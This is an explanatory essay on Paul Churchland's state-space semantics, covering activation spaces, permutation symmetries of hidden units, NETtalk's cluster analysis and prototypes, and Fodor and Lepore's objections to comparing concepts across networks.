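# State-Space Semantics and the Comparison of Representations Across Neural Networks

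## What is a network's activation space, and why do its axes differ from one network to the next?

State-space semantics is the philosopher Paul Churchland's theory of what the internal states of a neural network mean. On this theory, a network's concepts are places in a geometrical space whose axes are the network's processing units. Two networks that do the same job can have different units, and different numbers of them, so it is not obvious what it would take for both to have the same concept. Philosophers have argued over this since the early 1990s. Researchers face the same problem in practice when they measure how similar artificial networks are to one another or to brains.

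### A network with three layers

An artificial neural network consists of many simple, connected units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* divides them into input units, which receive the information to be processed, output units, where the result appears, and hidden units, which lie in between. Each unit has an activation, a number for how active it is, and each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number for how strongly one unit affects the next. To compute its activation, a hidden unit multiplies each input unit's activation by the weight of the connection between them, adds the products, and applies a fixed function to the total. The output units do the same with the hidden units' activations.

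The example philosophers have used most in this debate is NETtalk, a network that turns English spelling into speech sounds. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, gave it 203 input units, 80 hidden units and 26 output units. The input is a window of seven letters, with 29 units for each position, and the output is the sound of the middle letter. Most output units stand for features of sounds rather than whole sounds, such as whether the sound is voiced or where in the mouth it is made, and the rest mark stress and syllable boundaries. Each unit turns its total input $E$ into an activation of $1/(1+e^{-E})$, so every activation lies between 0 and 1.

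NETtalk's 18,629 weights start as small random numbers, and training changes them by backpropagation. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes this method as repeatedly adjusting the weights to shrink the difference between the network's output and the desired output.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg drew their starting weights at random from between −0.3 and 0.3, and remarked that this was necessary to differentiate the hidden units. If all the weights began equal, every hidden unit would compute the same total and receive the same correction, so all eighty would stay identical. Random weights make the units slightly different at the start, and training builds on those differences. Which unit ends up with which part of the work therefore depends on the random draw rather than on anything in English spelling.

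### Points and distances

The activation vector for an input is the list of activations, in order, that the input produces in a trained network's hidden units. In NETtalk, this list has eighty numbers. The activation space of the layer has one axis for each unit, and each activation vector is a point in it, just as a pair of numbers is a point on a sheet of graph paper. The arithmetic is the same for eighty axes as for two, even though a space with eighty axes can't be drawn.

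So take an invented network with only two hidden units and one output unit, whose job is to tell vowels from consonants. Suppose that the letter *a* produces the activation vector (0.9, 0.1), the letter *e* produces (0.8, 0.2) and the letter *k* produces (0.3, 0.9). The Euclidean distance between two of these points is the ordinary straight-line distance: subtract the vectors axis by axis, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. For *a* and *k* this gives

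$$\sqrt{(0.9-0.3)^2+(0.1-0.9)^2}=\sqrt{0.36+0.64}=1.0.$$

The distance between *a* and *e* is about 0.14, and between *e* and *k* about 0.86, so the two vowels lie close together and the consonant lies well away from both. With eighty hidden units, the same formula has eighty squared differences under the root. Nearness in this space affects what the network does because the output unit receives only these numbers as input. Unless its weights are very large, nearly equal vectors produce nearly equal outputs.

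### Exchanging two hidden units

The small network's output unit multiplies the first hidden unit's activation by 2 and the second's by −1, then adds the results. A total above zero means "vowel". The total is 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.1 = 1.7 for *a*, 1.4 for *e*, and −0.3 for *k*, so the network classifies all three letters correctly.

Swapping the two hidden units, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, produces a second network. In this network, the second unit computes what the first unit used to compute, and it connects to the output unit with the weight of 2.

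| Letter | Activation vector, network A | Activation vector, network B | Total at the output, both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 1.7 |
| *e* | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) | 1.4 |
| *k* | (0.3, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.3) | −0.3 |

The outgoing weights have to be swapped too. If only the incoming weights were swapped, the total for *a* would be 2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.9 = −0.7, and the network would classify *a* as a consonant.

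The same holds for a hidden layer of any size, and for every possible input. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, write the function that a network with one hidden layer computes as

$$f(\mathbf{x})=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{a}_j\,\sigma(\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{x}+b_j).$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the input, $N$ is the number of hidden units, $\mathbf{w}_j$ holds the weights into hidden unit $j$, $b_j$ is a constant that shifts the unit's threshold, $\sigma$ is the fixed function that yields its activation, and $\mathbf{a}_j$ holds the weights out of it. Each hidden unit contributes one term to the sum, so exchanging two units only reorders the terms and leaves the sum unchanged. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey of such changes, credit the point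 to a 1990 paper by Robert Hecht-Nielsen. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, count $H!$ orderings for a layer of $H$ hidden units, and each ordering gives an equivalent network. For NETtalk's eighty hidden units, $H!$ has 119 digits.

The two small networks behave identically and differ only in the order in which their units are listed, so comparing them axis by axis gives badly wrong results. The vectors for *a* in networks A and B are about 1.13 apart, which is further than *a* is from *k* within network A. If one space is laid over the other, B's *k* falls beside A's two vowels, and B's vowels fall beside A's *k*. "Unit 2" and "the second axis" refer only to a position in one network's list, not to anything the two networks share.

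Besides coming in a different order, an axis in one network may be a stretched or reversed version of an axis in another. Many current networks use hidden units that pass on a positive total unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Multiplying all the weights into such a unit by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten makes its activations ten times as large without changing the network's output. If a hidden unit instead uses the hyperbolic tangent, which gives activations between −1 and 1, reversing the sign of every weight into and out of the unit reverses its activations and again leaves the output unchanged. Zhao and colleagues list both cases.

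The number of axes can differ as well. Theiss and colleagues include duplicating a hidden unit among the changes that preserve a network's function. If we replace the first hidden unit in network A with two copies and split its outgoing weight of 2 into 1 and 1, the total for *a* is still 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7, but the activation vector becomes (0.9, 0.9, 0.1), a point in a space with three axes. A vector with two entries can't be subtracted from one with three, so the distance between the two networks' points for *a* is undefined. In practice, people also choose different sizes for their networks. Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained versions of NETtalk with various numbers of hidden units on the thousand most common English words. The standard version, with 80 hidden units, got 95% of sounds correct, and a version with 120 got 98%.

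Anyone who knew how these exact exchanges and copies were made could undo them. But networks trained separately from different random weights need not be reorderings of one another. After training many NETtalk networks, Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded that many different sets of weights performed about equally well. They could work out what some of the hidden units did, but could not find units in different networks that had the same function.

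### What the NETtalk clusters showed

Sejnowski and Rosenberg did find a pattern that recurred from network to network, in the distances between activation vectors. They used cluster analysis, which sorts points into groups within groups. The procedure starts with each point on its own and joins the two nearest into a group. It then joins the next nearest pair, whether of points or of groups, and repeats this until a single group contains everything. They took the distance between two groups to be the largest distance between a member of one and a member of the other. A tree diagram, or dendrogram, records the order of the joinings. Points that joined early sit on neighbouring twigs, and the last joining is the fork where the tree first divides.

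The training words contained 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as *c* with /k/ in "cat". For each pairing, Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged the activation of every hidden unit over all its occurrences in those words, which gave 79 points, each a vector of eighty numbers. The first fork of the resulting tree separated the vowels completely from the consonants. The vowels then grouped by letter, with the various sounds of *a* together, for example, while the consonants grouped more by sound. Patricia Churchland and Sejnowski (1990), in *Neural Representation and Neural Computation*, an account for philosophers, report that /p/ and /b/ lay very close together, as did all the pairings that end in the hard-*c* sound.

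No single axis separates vowels from consonants. Sejnowski and Rosenberg found one hidden unit that responded only to vowels, but most units took part in several regularities at once. According to Churchland and Sejnowski, about 15 of the 80 hidden units were highly active, on average, for a given letter-to-sound pairing. The distinction lies in the pattern of activity across the whole layer, so comparing distances between whole vectors could reveal it, while inspecting units one at a time mostly could not.

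Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that started from different random weights. The trained weights were completely different, but the trees showed the same hierarchies with some differences in detail. Churchland and Sejnowski add that the vowel groupings were very robust, while the arrangement of consonants varied more between networks.

The comparison covered only three networks, all of which learned from the same words and had to produce the same 26 output features. That output code already treats vowels and consonants differently, describing vowels by height (high, medium or low) and most consonants by type, such as stop, nasal or fricative. So some of the agreement at the top of the tree probably comes from the code that the experimenters chose. The similar arrangement of points in the three hidden layers is still a real finding, because the layers had no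 matching units and the training procedure did not specify any arrangement for them.

### Vehicle and content

Saying that all three networks represent vowels and consonants goes a step beyond the measurements behind this result. Philosophers' distinction between the vehicle and the content of a representation shows where that step occurs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines the vehicle as the internal symbol, signal or aspect of activity that has the function of carrying some content. The content is the thing outside the system that the vehicle represents: an object, a property, a category, a relation or a whole state of affairs. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a post for AI interpretability researchers, gives the example of a map, where the lines on the paper are the vehicle and the territory is the content.

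Maps also show that vehicle and content can vary independently. Two maps of one island may have different scales, colours and symbols and still show the same coast, while a blue line may be a river on one map and a motorway on another. The same is true of the small networks above. Activation vectors near (0.9, 0.2) go with vowels in network A and with a consonant in network B, so the same vehicle, if a vehicle is just a list of numbers, goes with different letters in the two networks. The letter *a* also has quite different vectors in the two networks, though both classify it as a vowel.

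In NETtalk, the vehicle at any moment is the pattern of activation across the eighty hidden units. Its content, if it has one, is something like "this *c* has a hard sound". The cluster analysis measured only the vehicles, by how close these patterns lie to one another. Getting from vehicles to content requires a theory of content, which explains why a given vehicle represents one thing rather than another. Williams and colleagues give the example of a representation of cats, where the theory must explain why it is about cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Such a theory might appeal to the inputs that produce the vehicle, the behaviour it leads to or, as Churchland's did, its position in activation space.

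That last option makes the interchangeability of hidden units a philosophical problem as well as a technical one. A position is relative to something, and if that something is a set of axes, each network has its own. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) asked how one can tell when two networks are representing their inputs in the same way, given that they may have different numbers of units and different connection weights. An answer needs some account of what "the same way" means for systems that have no unit or axis in common.

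## What did Churchland mean by placing concepts in activation space?

Churchland built his theory to explain how a single brain represents the world, and the comparison of two brains came up only later. He proposed it in 1986 in "Some Reductive Strategies in Cognitive Neurobiology", which dealt mainly with the senses and the control of movement. In *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989), a book of essays, he applied it to the hidden layers of trained networks. *The Engine of Reason, the Seat of the Soul* (1995) presented it to general readers. Throughout, he held that a state's position in a space of possible states determines what it represents, and that nearby states represent similar things.

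### From tastes to faces

In the argument from the senses, a single point in a space with $n$ axes can represent a situation that varies in $n$ ways. Churchland (1990), in *Representation and high-speed computation in neural networks*, added that a nervous system can realise such a point, in the simplest case, with $n$ nerve fibres, each firing at a rate that gives one coordinate.

*Paul M. Churchland end (IV)* (Leitl, 1997), a mailing-list post, reproduces a passage from that chapter in which the first example is taste. Churchland supposed that four pathways run from the mouth to the brain, one for each type of receptor: sweet, sour, salty and bitter. A sweet taste is a high value on one pathway and low values on the other three. Every taste a person can have is then a point in a space with four axes, and the closer two points are, the more alike the tastes seem.

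A few axes can define many distinct positions, because each new axis multiplies the number. With ten distinguishable levels on each axis, the four-axis taste space has 10⁴ positions, and a six-axis space for smell has a million. A dog's smell space with seven axes and thirty levels on each would have about 22 billion. For faces, Churchland suggested perhaps twenty axes, each for a feature such as nose length or facial width. Five levels on each would allow 5²⁰ positions, about 95 trillion.

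These figures count the codes available in principle. They assume that values on different axes vary independently, but facial measurements probably don't, since people with wide faces will tend to have wide noses. Even if the number for faces were ten thousand times smaller, though, there would still be a code for everyone alive.

The 1995 book has a drawing of a face space with only three axes, which Churchland called highly unrealistic, since the real space probably has at least twenty. One axis is nose width. If the others were the distance between the eyes and the fullness of the mouth, one man's face might lie at (0.4, 0.6, 0.5). A photograph of him when older might lie at (0.5, 0.6, 0.5), which is 0.1 away, while a stranger at (0.9, 0.2, 0.3) would be 0.67 away. Churchland used this kind of closeness to explain why photographs of the young and the old Einstein look alike. All the views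 of one person occupy a small region of the space, and members of a family occupy neighbouring regions.

The distance between two faces in the space depends on what the axes measure. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, Churchland's most persistent critics, used this same drawing to make the point in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999). They observed that if the nose-width axis instead measured the weight of the face's owner, distances would no longer predict which faces people find similar. The theory therefore needs a reason to choose one set of axes over another. Churchland had simply picked plausible axes for faces.

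### Mines, rocks and prototypes

In a trained network, by contrast, the axes are the hidden units, and training determines how those units respond. Churchland's favourite example was a network that R. Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski described in 1988. It had to tell the sonar echo of a metal cylinder, which stood in for an undersea mine, from that of a similarly shaped rock. Gorman and Sejnowski had 208 echoes, recorded from many angles, and described each by sixty numbers for the energy in different frequency bands. The network had an input unit for each number, up to 24 hidden units, and two output units, one for each answer.

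Before training, the activation vectors for mine echoes and rock echoes are mixed together in the hidden layer's activation space. As backpropagation adjusts the weights, the two groups of vectors move apart until a boundary divides the space into a region for mines and a region for rocks. Churchland called this division a partition and identified the network's concepts with the regions. Each region contains a prototype, the position of a typical example. Bickle, Mandik and Landreth (2019), in *Supplement to The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, adapt a diagram of this arrangement from the 1989 book and define the prototype as the region's centre point or a small volume around it.

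In an invented version of the network with two hidden units, the activation vectors for mine echoes average (0.8, 0.2) and those for rock echoes average (0.2, 0.7). These averages are the prototypes. The first hidden unit connects only to the "mine" output and the second only to the "rock" output, both with a weight of 1, so the network classifies an echo as a mine whenever the first activation is larger than the second.

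| Echo | Activation vector | Distance to mine prototype | Distance to rock prototype | "Mine" total minus "rock" total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly typical mine | (0.80, 0.20) | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Slightly unusual mine | (0.70, 0.30) | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Extreme case | (0.95, 0.05) | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Faint case | (0.25, 0.20) | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The first two rows fit Churchland's description well. An echo new to the network falls near the mine prototype, the network classifies it as a mine, and the margin is smaller for the less typical echo.

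The other two rows show that the network doesn't measure distances to prototypes. It classifies the faint echo as a mine although the rock prototype is nearer, and it favours "mine" more strongly for the extreme echo than for the typical one. The output weights fix the boundary between the two concepts, and an observer calculates the prototypes afterwards. When output units take weighted sums of the hidden activations, the points where the two sums are equal form a straight line or a flat plane, not the irregular surface in the diagram by Bickle and colleagues. A curved boundary would need another layer of units between the hidden layer and the output.

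Saying that a concept is a region of activation space is different from saying that it is a prototype. The region captures how the network sorts its inputs, while the prototype captures which inputs are central. Whether centrality affects behaviour depends on how the rest of the system uses the activation vector.

### Recognition and understanding

For Churchland, recognising something means that an input pushes the hidden layer into the region around a prototype. *On the Nature of Explanation* (1995), an essay first published in Churchland's 1989 book, extends this account to understanding. On this view, a person comes to understand a puzzling case when it activates the prototype of a general type about which they already have detailed information.

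The sight of steam coming from under a car's bonnet may activate a driver's prototype for overheating engines. This prototype includes things the driver has not observed, such as a probable loss of coolant, the danger of opening the radiator cap and the likelihood that the engine will soon stop. Churchland thought that this single mechanism of prototype activation could account for many kinds of explanation, because there are prototypes for clusters of properties, causal processes and social situations.

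Churchland offered this as an alternative to a standard account in the philosophy of science, which holds that an explanation is an argument deriving the event from a law of nature. People often understand a situation in a fraction of a second, which leaves little time to derive anything, and many couldn't state the relevant law. This is a fair objection to the standard account as a description of how people think, but its defenders mainly meant to describe what makes an explanation good.

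The mine network is a poor model of understanding, however, because it uses its mine prototype only to output "mine". Understanding would differ from sorting because the activation vector makes further information available to other processes, and the example has no other processes. Causal processes are also hard to represent as points, because they are sequences in time. Churchland's solution was to let a prototype be a path. He had already described a cat's stride as a closed loop in a space with axes for the angles of the hip, knee and ankle. In a review of the 1995 book *The Engine of Reason, the Seat of the Soul*, Yee (1996) reports that Churchland went on to recurrent networks, in which activity feeds back into earlier layers, as systems that could recognise and control causal processes.

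### Typical birds and unspoken beliefs

The view's appeal came partly from psychology. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch showed that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. They rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, and they are quicker to agree that a robin is a bird. The traditional idea that a concept is a definition does not easily explain this, since robins and penguins satisfy the definition of a bird equally well. If a concept is a region with a centre, robins can lie near the middle and penguins near the edge. The view explains graded judgements of similarity in the same way, as reflecting distances in the space.

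The problem shown in the table limits how well this works. If the strength of a simple output unit determined how quickly people agree that something is a bird, they would respond faster to the most extreme bird than to the most typical one. To reproduce Rosch's result, a network must respond to how close an example is to the centre. Some recurrent networks do this because their activity settles into the same stored pattern from many starting points, and settles faster when it starts nearby. The typicality findings therefore support networks of this kind, not every network that partitions its activation space.

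Churchland also wanted an account of thought without sentences in the head. He opposed the view that believing Mars is warmer than Venus means storing a sentence-like structure in the brain, and that thinking means drawing inferences from such structures. Churchland and Sejnowski use this example to present the argument that neuroscience can't explain the mind, because logical relations hold between contents while only causal relations hold between neurons. They reply that the relation between a state and what it is about will turn out to be neurobiological, and will depend on which features of the world a species' nervous system has come to respond to. Paul Churchland pointed to abilities that sentences seem ill-suited to capture. Almost anyone can recognise a friend's face, but few people could describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out. A backpropagation network learns such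 skills by changing its weights, without ever storing a sentence.

Churchland also argued from beliefs that nobody has put into words. Most people believe that penguins don't wear hats in the wild, though they have never considered the question, and a brain that stored a sentence for every such belief would need an endless list. He suggested that separate beliefs, like separate views of a hologram, are slices through a single store of information, and that they agree with one another because they come from the same source.

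Churchland said much less about complex thoughts. He imagined a space for the whole of English in which the grammatical sentences would lie on one surface and logical relations would appear as spatial ones, but admitted that he did not know how to construct it. Adding the vectors for the words in a sentence would not be enough, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would get the same point. Later researchers found ways to encode word order in vectors, but a partition with prototypes does not do so by itself.

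### Earlier and parallel spatial theories

Churchland presented geometrical representation as a sharp departure from what cognitive psychologists had assumed. Fodor and Lepore objected that psychologists had used semantic spaces for decades, and cited *The Measurement of Meaning*, which Charles Osgood, George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum published in 1957. Osgood's group asked people to rate words on seven-point scales between opposites such as good and bad, strong and weak, or active and passive. Ratings on many of these scales rose and fell together, and three underlying axes accounted for much of the variation: evaluation, potency and activity. Each word then had a position, and the distance between two words measured their difference in meaning. But the method mostly captures emotional tone, so a word for a person and a word for a meal could both rate as good, strong and active. Fodor and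 Lepore added that most psychologists who worked with such spaces concluded that the spaces answered no questions.

Roger Shepard started from judgements of similarity, or from how often people confuse one item with another, rather than choosing scales first. He then had a computer find an arrangement of points whose distances fit the data. In 1987 he argued that generalisation follows a law in such spaces. If an animal has learned a response to one stimulus, the probability that it will give the same response to another falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them. This is much better evidence than Churchland had that distance can stand for similarity. But in 1977 Amos Tversky reported that people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea, whereas the distance between two points is the same in both directions. Defenders of spatial models can account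 for this by adding a bias towards prominent items, but then distance alone no longer explains the judgements.

Peter Gärdenfors's *Conceptual Spaces* (2000) presents the view closest to Churchland's. Its axes are qualities such as hue, weight and pitch, and a natural property is a convex region, meaning that any point between two members is also a member. Gärdenfors showed that assigning every point to its nearest prototype divides the space into such regions. Distance to a prototype thus determines membership by definition, whereas in the mine network the output weights determine it. Gärdenfors also placed his spaces at a level of description between neural networks and language, so he never meant the axes to be neurons.

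In all three spaces, the axes stand for properties, or at least for respects in which things can be alike. Fodor and Lepore argue that such a space adds little to the old theory that a concept is a bundle of features. A feature list gives each feature a value of 1 or 0. If the features are having feathers, flying, laying eggs and swimming, a robin is (1, 1, 1, 0) and a penguin is (1, 0, 1, 1). The squared distance between them is 2, the number of features on which they differ. A feature list is therefore a space in which only the corners are occupied, and Churchland's version also allows the positions in between.

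The mathematics is right, so the geometry alone cannot answer questions that feature theories left open, such as which features are basic. Still, the positions in between allow a gradual change from one category to another and a path for a process that unfolds in time. The coordinates also come from different sources. A psychologist writes a feature list to describe what people know, while a network acquires its hidden activations through training and uses them to produce its output.

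Churchland's best reply is that the axes of a hidden layer may not be features. Few of the activations of NETtalk's eighty hidden units stand for anything nameable, so they are not a feature list in the traditional sense. But he can give this reply only if the axes are units, and his own examples often treat them as properties.

### Axes as properties and axes as neurons

Fodor and Lepore found that the axes in Churchland's 1995 book sometimes stand for properties and sometimes for neurons. The axes of the face space are properties of faces, while a later drawing shows a cube with axes named after neurons. The shift goes back to the simplest case in the 1990 chapter, where each fibre carries one variable and the two kinds of axis therefore coincide. Taste, as Churchland described it, fits this case because the pathway from the sweet receptors is both a physical channel and a measure of sweetness.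 The cat's leg does not fit, since its three axes are joint angles and Churchland did not suggest that three neurons each carry one of them.

If each axis stands for a property, a state's coordinates give its content directly. A point at 0.9 on the axis for nose width represents a face as having a wide nose. This theory is clear, but something other than position in the space has to explain why the axis stands for nose width.

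If each axis is a neuron, the coordinates are only levels of activity. They are easy to measure and need no interpretation, but they don't by themselves give a point its content, as the two small networks with exchanged hidden units showed. Whatever content a point has must come from something else, such as its distances to other points.

Many researchers in the 1980s assumed that each hidden unit stood for a microfeature, a property too fine-grained to correspond to an ordinary word or concept. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, for instance, described a representation of a cup of coffee as a pattern over units for such things as an upright container, a hot liquid and a burnt smell. If every unit works like this, each neural axis is also a semantic axis, and either label is accurate.

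Trained networks gave this assumption only patchy support. NETtalk's vowel-only unit fit it, but the clearest counterexample is a face-recognition network that Churchland discussed at length in the 1995 book. Garrison Cottrell and his colleagues trained this network on photographs, using a 64 by 64 grid of input units and 80 hidden units. When they worked out which input would excite each hidden unit most, they found in every case a blurred pattern that covered the whole image and looked something like a face. They found no unit for nose width or the distance between the eyes. The network could recognise people, and its activation space had regions for different individuals, but its axes were not the ones in Churchland's drawing.

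Churchland's explanations of typicality and similarity can still hold despite this result, because they depend on distances between points, not on labels for the axes. The result is a bigger problem for his account of content. The face space had seemed to show how a position could have a meaning, but only because its axes had been given meanings beforehand. Churchland did not rest his case squarely on the relations among the points until 1998, under pressure from Fodor and Lepore.

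## Why did Fodor and Lepore deny that two networks could share a concept?

Fodor and Lepore first attacked Churchland's theory in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992). They argued that it committed him to semantic holism, the view that the content of each of a person's thoughts depends on the contents of all that person's other thoughts. In Laakso and Cottrell's example, what I mean in thinking "That's a dog" would depend on what I mean in thinking "That's a lightbulb". Fodor and Lepore concluded that Churchland could not explain how two people, or two networks, ever have the same concept, or even similar ones.

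Churchland published a reply in 1993. The collection *The Churchlands and Their Critics* reprinted it in 1996 along with a second reply. Neither reply satisfied Fodor and Lepore, who restated their objections as three questions in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*.

### Holism and sameness of meaning

The way people learn scientific terms gives some support to holism. Block (1996), in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, points out that students of Newtonian physics learn "force", "mass", "kinetic energy" and "momentum" together, while learning to solve problems with them. They can't learn these terms from definitions in words they already understand, because there are no such definitions. This suggests that the meaning of each term depends on the others.

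If everything a person believes helps determine the content of their thoughts, then no two people ever have thoughts with the same content, because no two people have exactly the same beliefs. According to Laakso and Cottrell, Fodor and Lepore thought that this would make communication, language learning, psychological explanation and scientific progress impossible. If my thoughts about dogs have a content that yours can't have, then you can't grasp what I tell you about dogs. A child couldn't learn a language a few words at a time, because understanding any of it would require understanding all of it. And two physicists who seemed to disagree about mass wouldn't really be disagreeing, because they would mean different things by the word.

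Block regards the threat to psychology as the major problem. Psychologists want to say that people who believe it is raining and want to stay dry tend to take an umbrella. But if nobody else shares Ann's exact belief that it is raining, this generalisation applies only to Ann.

One way to avoid holism is to let only some beliefs fix the content of a concept, and philosophers traditionally used the analytic/synthetic distinction to pick out which ones. An analytic sentence, such as "bachelors are unmarried", is true because of its meaning alone, while the truth of a synthetic sentence, such as "most bachelors rent their homes", also depends on how the world is. On this view, two people share the concept BACHELOR (capitals mark a concept rather than a word) if they accept the same analytic truths about bachelors, even if they disagree about everything else.

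W. V. Quine attacked the distinction in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), arguing that every attempt to explain it relied on some notion, such as sameness of meaning, that needed explaining just as much. Fodor and Lepore agreed with Quine that there is no such distinction. Without it, philosophers who think that a person's beliefs fix the content of their concepts have no principled way to say which beliefs do so, and it becomes hard to avoid counting them all.

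Many philosophers hoped that your concept of a dog, even if never identical to mine, could be similar enough for us to understand each other. Pessin (1995), in *In Defense of Conceptual Holism*, defends holism in a related way, arguing that the problems Fodor and Lepore describe arise for it in principle but not in practice. But an appeal to similarity is incomplete without an account of what makes two contents similar. According to *De uma semântica conceptual para uma neurosemântica*, the philosopher João Fonseca's survey of the dispute, Fodor and Lepore thought Churchland had actually tried to give one. He offered a space in which the distance between two concepts could be small without being zero.

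### The argument from dimensions

Fodor and Lepore replied that a distance of this kind presupposes the very sameness of meaning that it was supposed to replace. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Two concepts are similar in content only if they occupy similar positions in the same state space.
2. Two people have the same state space only if their spaces have the same dimensions.
3. The dimensions are semantic, meaning that each stands for a property, so two dimensions are the same only if they have the same meaning.
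4. Therefore, nobody can say that two people's concepts are similar without first saying when two dimensions have the same meaning.
5. But this is a question about sameness of meaning, which the appeal to similarity was meant to avoid.

In the passage that Laakso and Cottrell quote from the 1992 book, Fodor and Lepore call the result "the old semantic identity problem back again".

A numerical example illustrates the second and third steps. Suppose you and I each have a concept at the point (0.7, 0.4). If your axes are size and fierceness, you are thinking of something large and fairly placid, perhaps a Newfoundland dog. If mine are sweetness and saltiness, I may be thinking of salted caramel. We can't infer from the matching coordinates that our concepts are similar, because similar positions indicate similar contents only when the axes mean the same thing.

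The same argument applies to artificial networks. If each network's hidden units define its own space, two networks with different units seem to have no common space in which to compare their concepts. In *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, Calvo Garzon (1999) quotes a stronger claim from Fodor and Lepore's chapter, that if all the paths leading to a node help make it the node it is, only identical networks can have nodes of the same type, and that in practice no two networks are identical. Fodor and Lepore were discussing Quine's picture of a person's beliefs as an interconnected web, but Calvo Garzon argues that the point applies equally to state-space semantics.

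Calvo Garzon also insists that Fodor and Lepore's complaint is about what sharing a concept would consist in, not about whether anyone could detect it. Laakso and Cottrell instead take Fodor and Lepore to claim that we could never determine whether two semantic spaces have similar sets of relations. On their reading, a good way of measuring those relations would answer the objection, but on Calvo Garzon's, one would also have to show that what is measured is content. His reading fits the five steps better, since none of them mentions what anyone can find out.

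### Which properties are the dimensions?

The argument does not rule out that some independent fact settles which dimensions everybody has. The first of the three questions in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* is what that fact could be. A theorist can describe TOMATO by giving it a high value on an axis for redness, but could also start with an axis for being a tomato and describe RED by giving it a high value there. Fodor and Lepore compare this with the old puzzle of why one should define "mother" in terms of "parent" rather than the other way round.

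The choice of axes matters because a position in a space describes a concept only in terms of the axes and does not explain how the axes are related. The more axes a theorist treats as basic, the fewer facts about meaning the theory explains. At the extreme, every concept has its own axis. With only three concepts, DOG would be at (1, 0, 0), WOLF at (0, 1, 0) and TEAPOT at (0, 0, 1). Every pair would be √2 apart, so DOG would be no closer to WOLF than to TEAPOT, and the space would not show that dogs are more like wolves than like teapots.

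Concept empiricism, usually associated with David Hume, offers a simple solution. It holds that the basic concepts are sensory and that people build all their other concepts from these. Redness is then an axis because eyes respond to it, and TOMATO is a position defined by redness, roundness and other sensory properties. Fonseca reports Fodor and Lepore's suggestion that, on this view, two creatures would have the same space if their sense organs were identical in every detail.

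Fodor and Lepore suspected that Churchland, like many cognitive scientists, was an empiricist at heart. His examples gave them some reason to, since tastes, smells and faces are all things people perceive. But they considered empiricism deeply implausible. It is hard to see how colours, sounds and textures could combine to form the concept of a debt or a prime number. They therefore argued that Churchland had to either accept empiricism or admit that he had no account of when two dimensions are the same.

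Churchland didn't want to be an empiricist of this kind either. His second reply, as Fonseca describes it, relied on distributed coding, in which many units together represent each thing and no unit is dedicated to one thing. His example was Cottrell's face-recognition network. Each hidden unit's pattern is a blurred whole face, and together the units tell faces apart with almost perfect accuracy. Churchland said such codes are the norm in neural networks.

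Fonseca thinks this defeats the objection, because it makes no sense to ask which nameable property each axis of such a space expresses. It does show that an axis for redness and an axis for tomatoes aren't the only options for this sort of network. It also weakens the charge of empiricism, because a blurred pattern covering a whole face isn't one of Hume's simple sensations. But it means Churchland can no longer rely on labelled axes, as he did in the face space, to explain what the points represent. Distributed coding also doesn't show that two networks have the same axes, since two separately trained face networks may well end up with different blurred patterns.

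In 1999, after both replies had been published, Fodor and Lepore wrote that if Churchland had a better solution than empiricism, they couldn't find it.

Some philosophers think Churchland should have accepted the empiricist solution. In *Empiricism and State Space Semantics* (2005), Jesse Prinz argues that empiricism is more workable than either side thought, and that it might allow state-space semantics to withstand Fodor and Lepore's objections. But he also thinks empiricism raises further difficulties for the theory, so he does not conclude that Churchland wins the debate.

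Even if all concepts were built from sensory ones, people would not necessarily share a space. Someone with red-green colour blindness does not have exactly the same sense organs as someone with ordinary vision. If sharing a space requires identical sense organs, these two people can't share even the concept of a lemon. An empiricist would need a looser standard and would have to say how much difference it allows.

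### What gives a dimension its meaning?

If we had settled on a list of dimensions that included redness, Fodor and Lepore would next ask what makes that axis stand for redness rather than, say, ripeness.

Fodor and Lepore took Churchland to hold that a concept gets its content from its inferential role, meaning the conclusions a person draws when applying it. On this reading, placing DOG high on an axis for being an animal means that the inference from "it's a dog" to "it's an animal" is part of what makes the concept DOG. Since the axis gives DOG some of its content, explaining the axis's content in terms of DOG would be circular. One could treat the axis as a point in some further space, but then the content of that space's axes would need explaining too.

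Churchland's reply, as Fodor and Lepore understood it by 1999, was that causal relations to the world fix what the axes mean. On this view, something in the brain stands for redness because red things cause it to be active. Fodor and Lepore did not object to this account of the axes, but they asked why it should apply only to axes. If red things can give the redness axis its meaning directly, then dogs should be able to give DOG its meaning directly too, and its position in a space would not be needed to explain that meaning.

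Fodor had his own reasons to welcome this result, having long defended a causal theory of content. On that theory, a thought is about dogs because of how dogs cause such thoughts, whatever else the thinker believes. A vet and a toddler can therefore both have the concept DOG, and holism no longer threatens the idea that people share concepts.

Churchland could reply that causal relations may suit some concepts better than others. Red surfaces act on the eye fairly directly, but people think about perfect vacuums and unicorns without ever having been in causal contact with either. A theorist could let causes fix the content of perceptual representations and let relations to these representations fix the rest. This is a two-factor theory, and Fodor and Lepore noted that philosophers who worked with sameness of meaning had also been asked to say where one factor stops and the other begins. The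 question is fair, but it doesn't show that the division is impossible.

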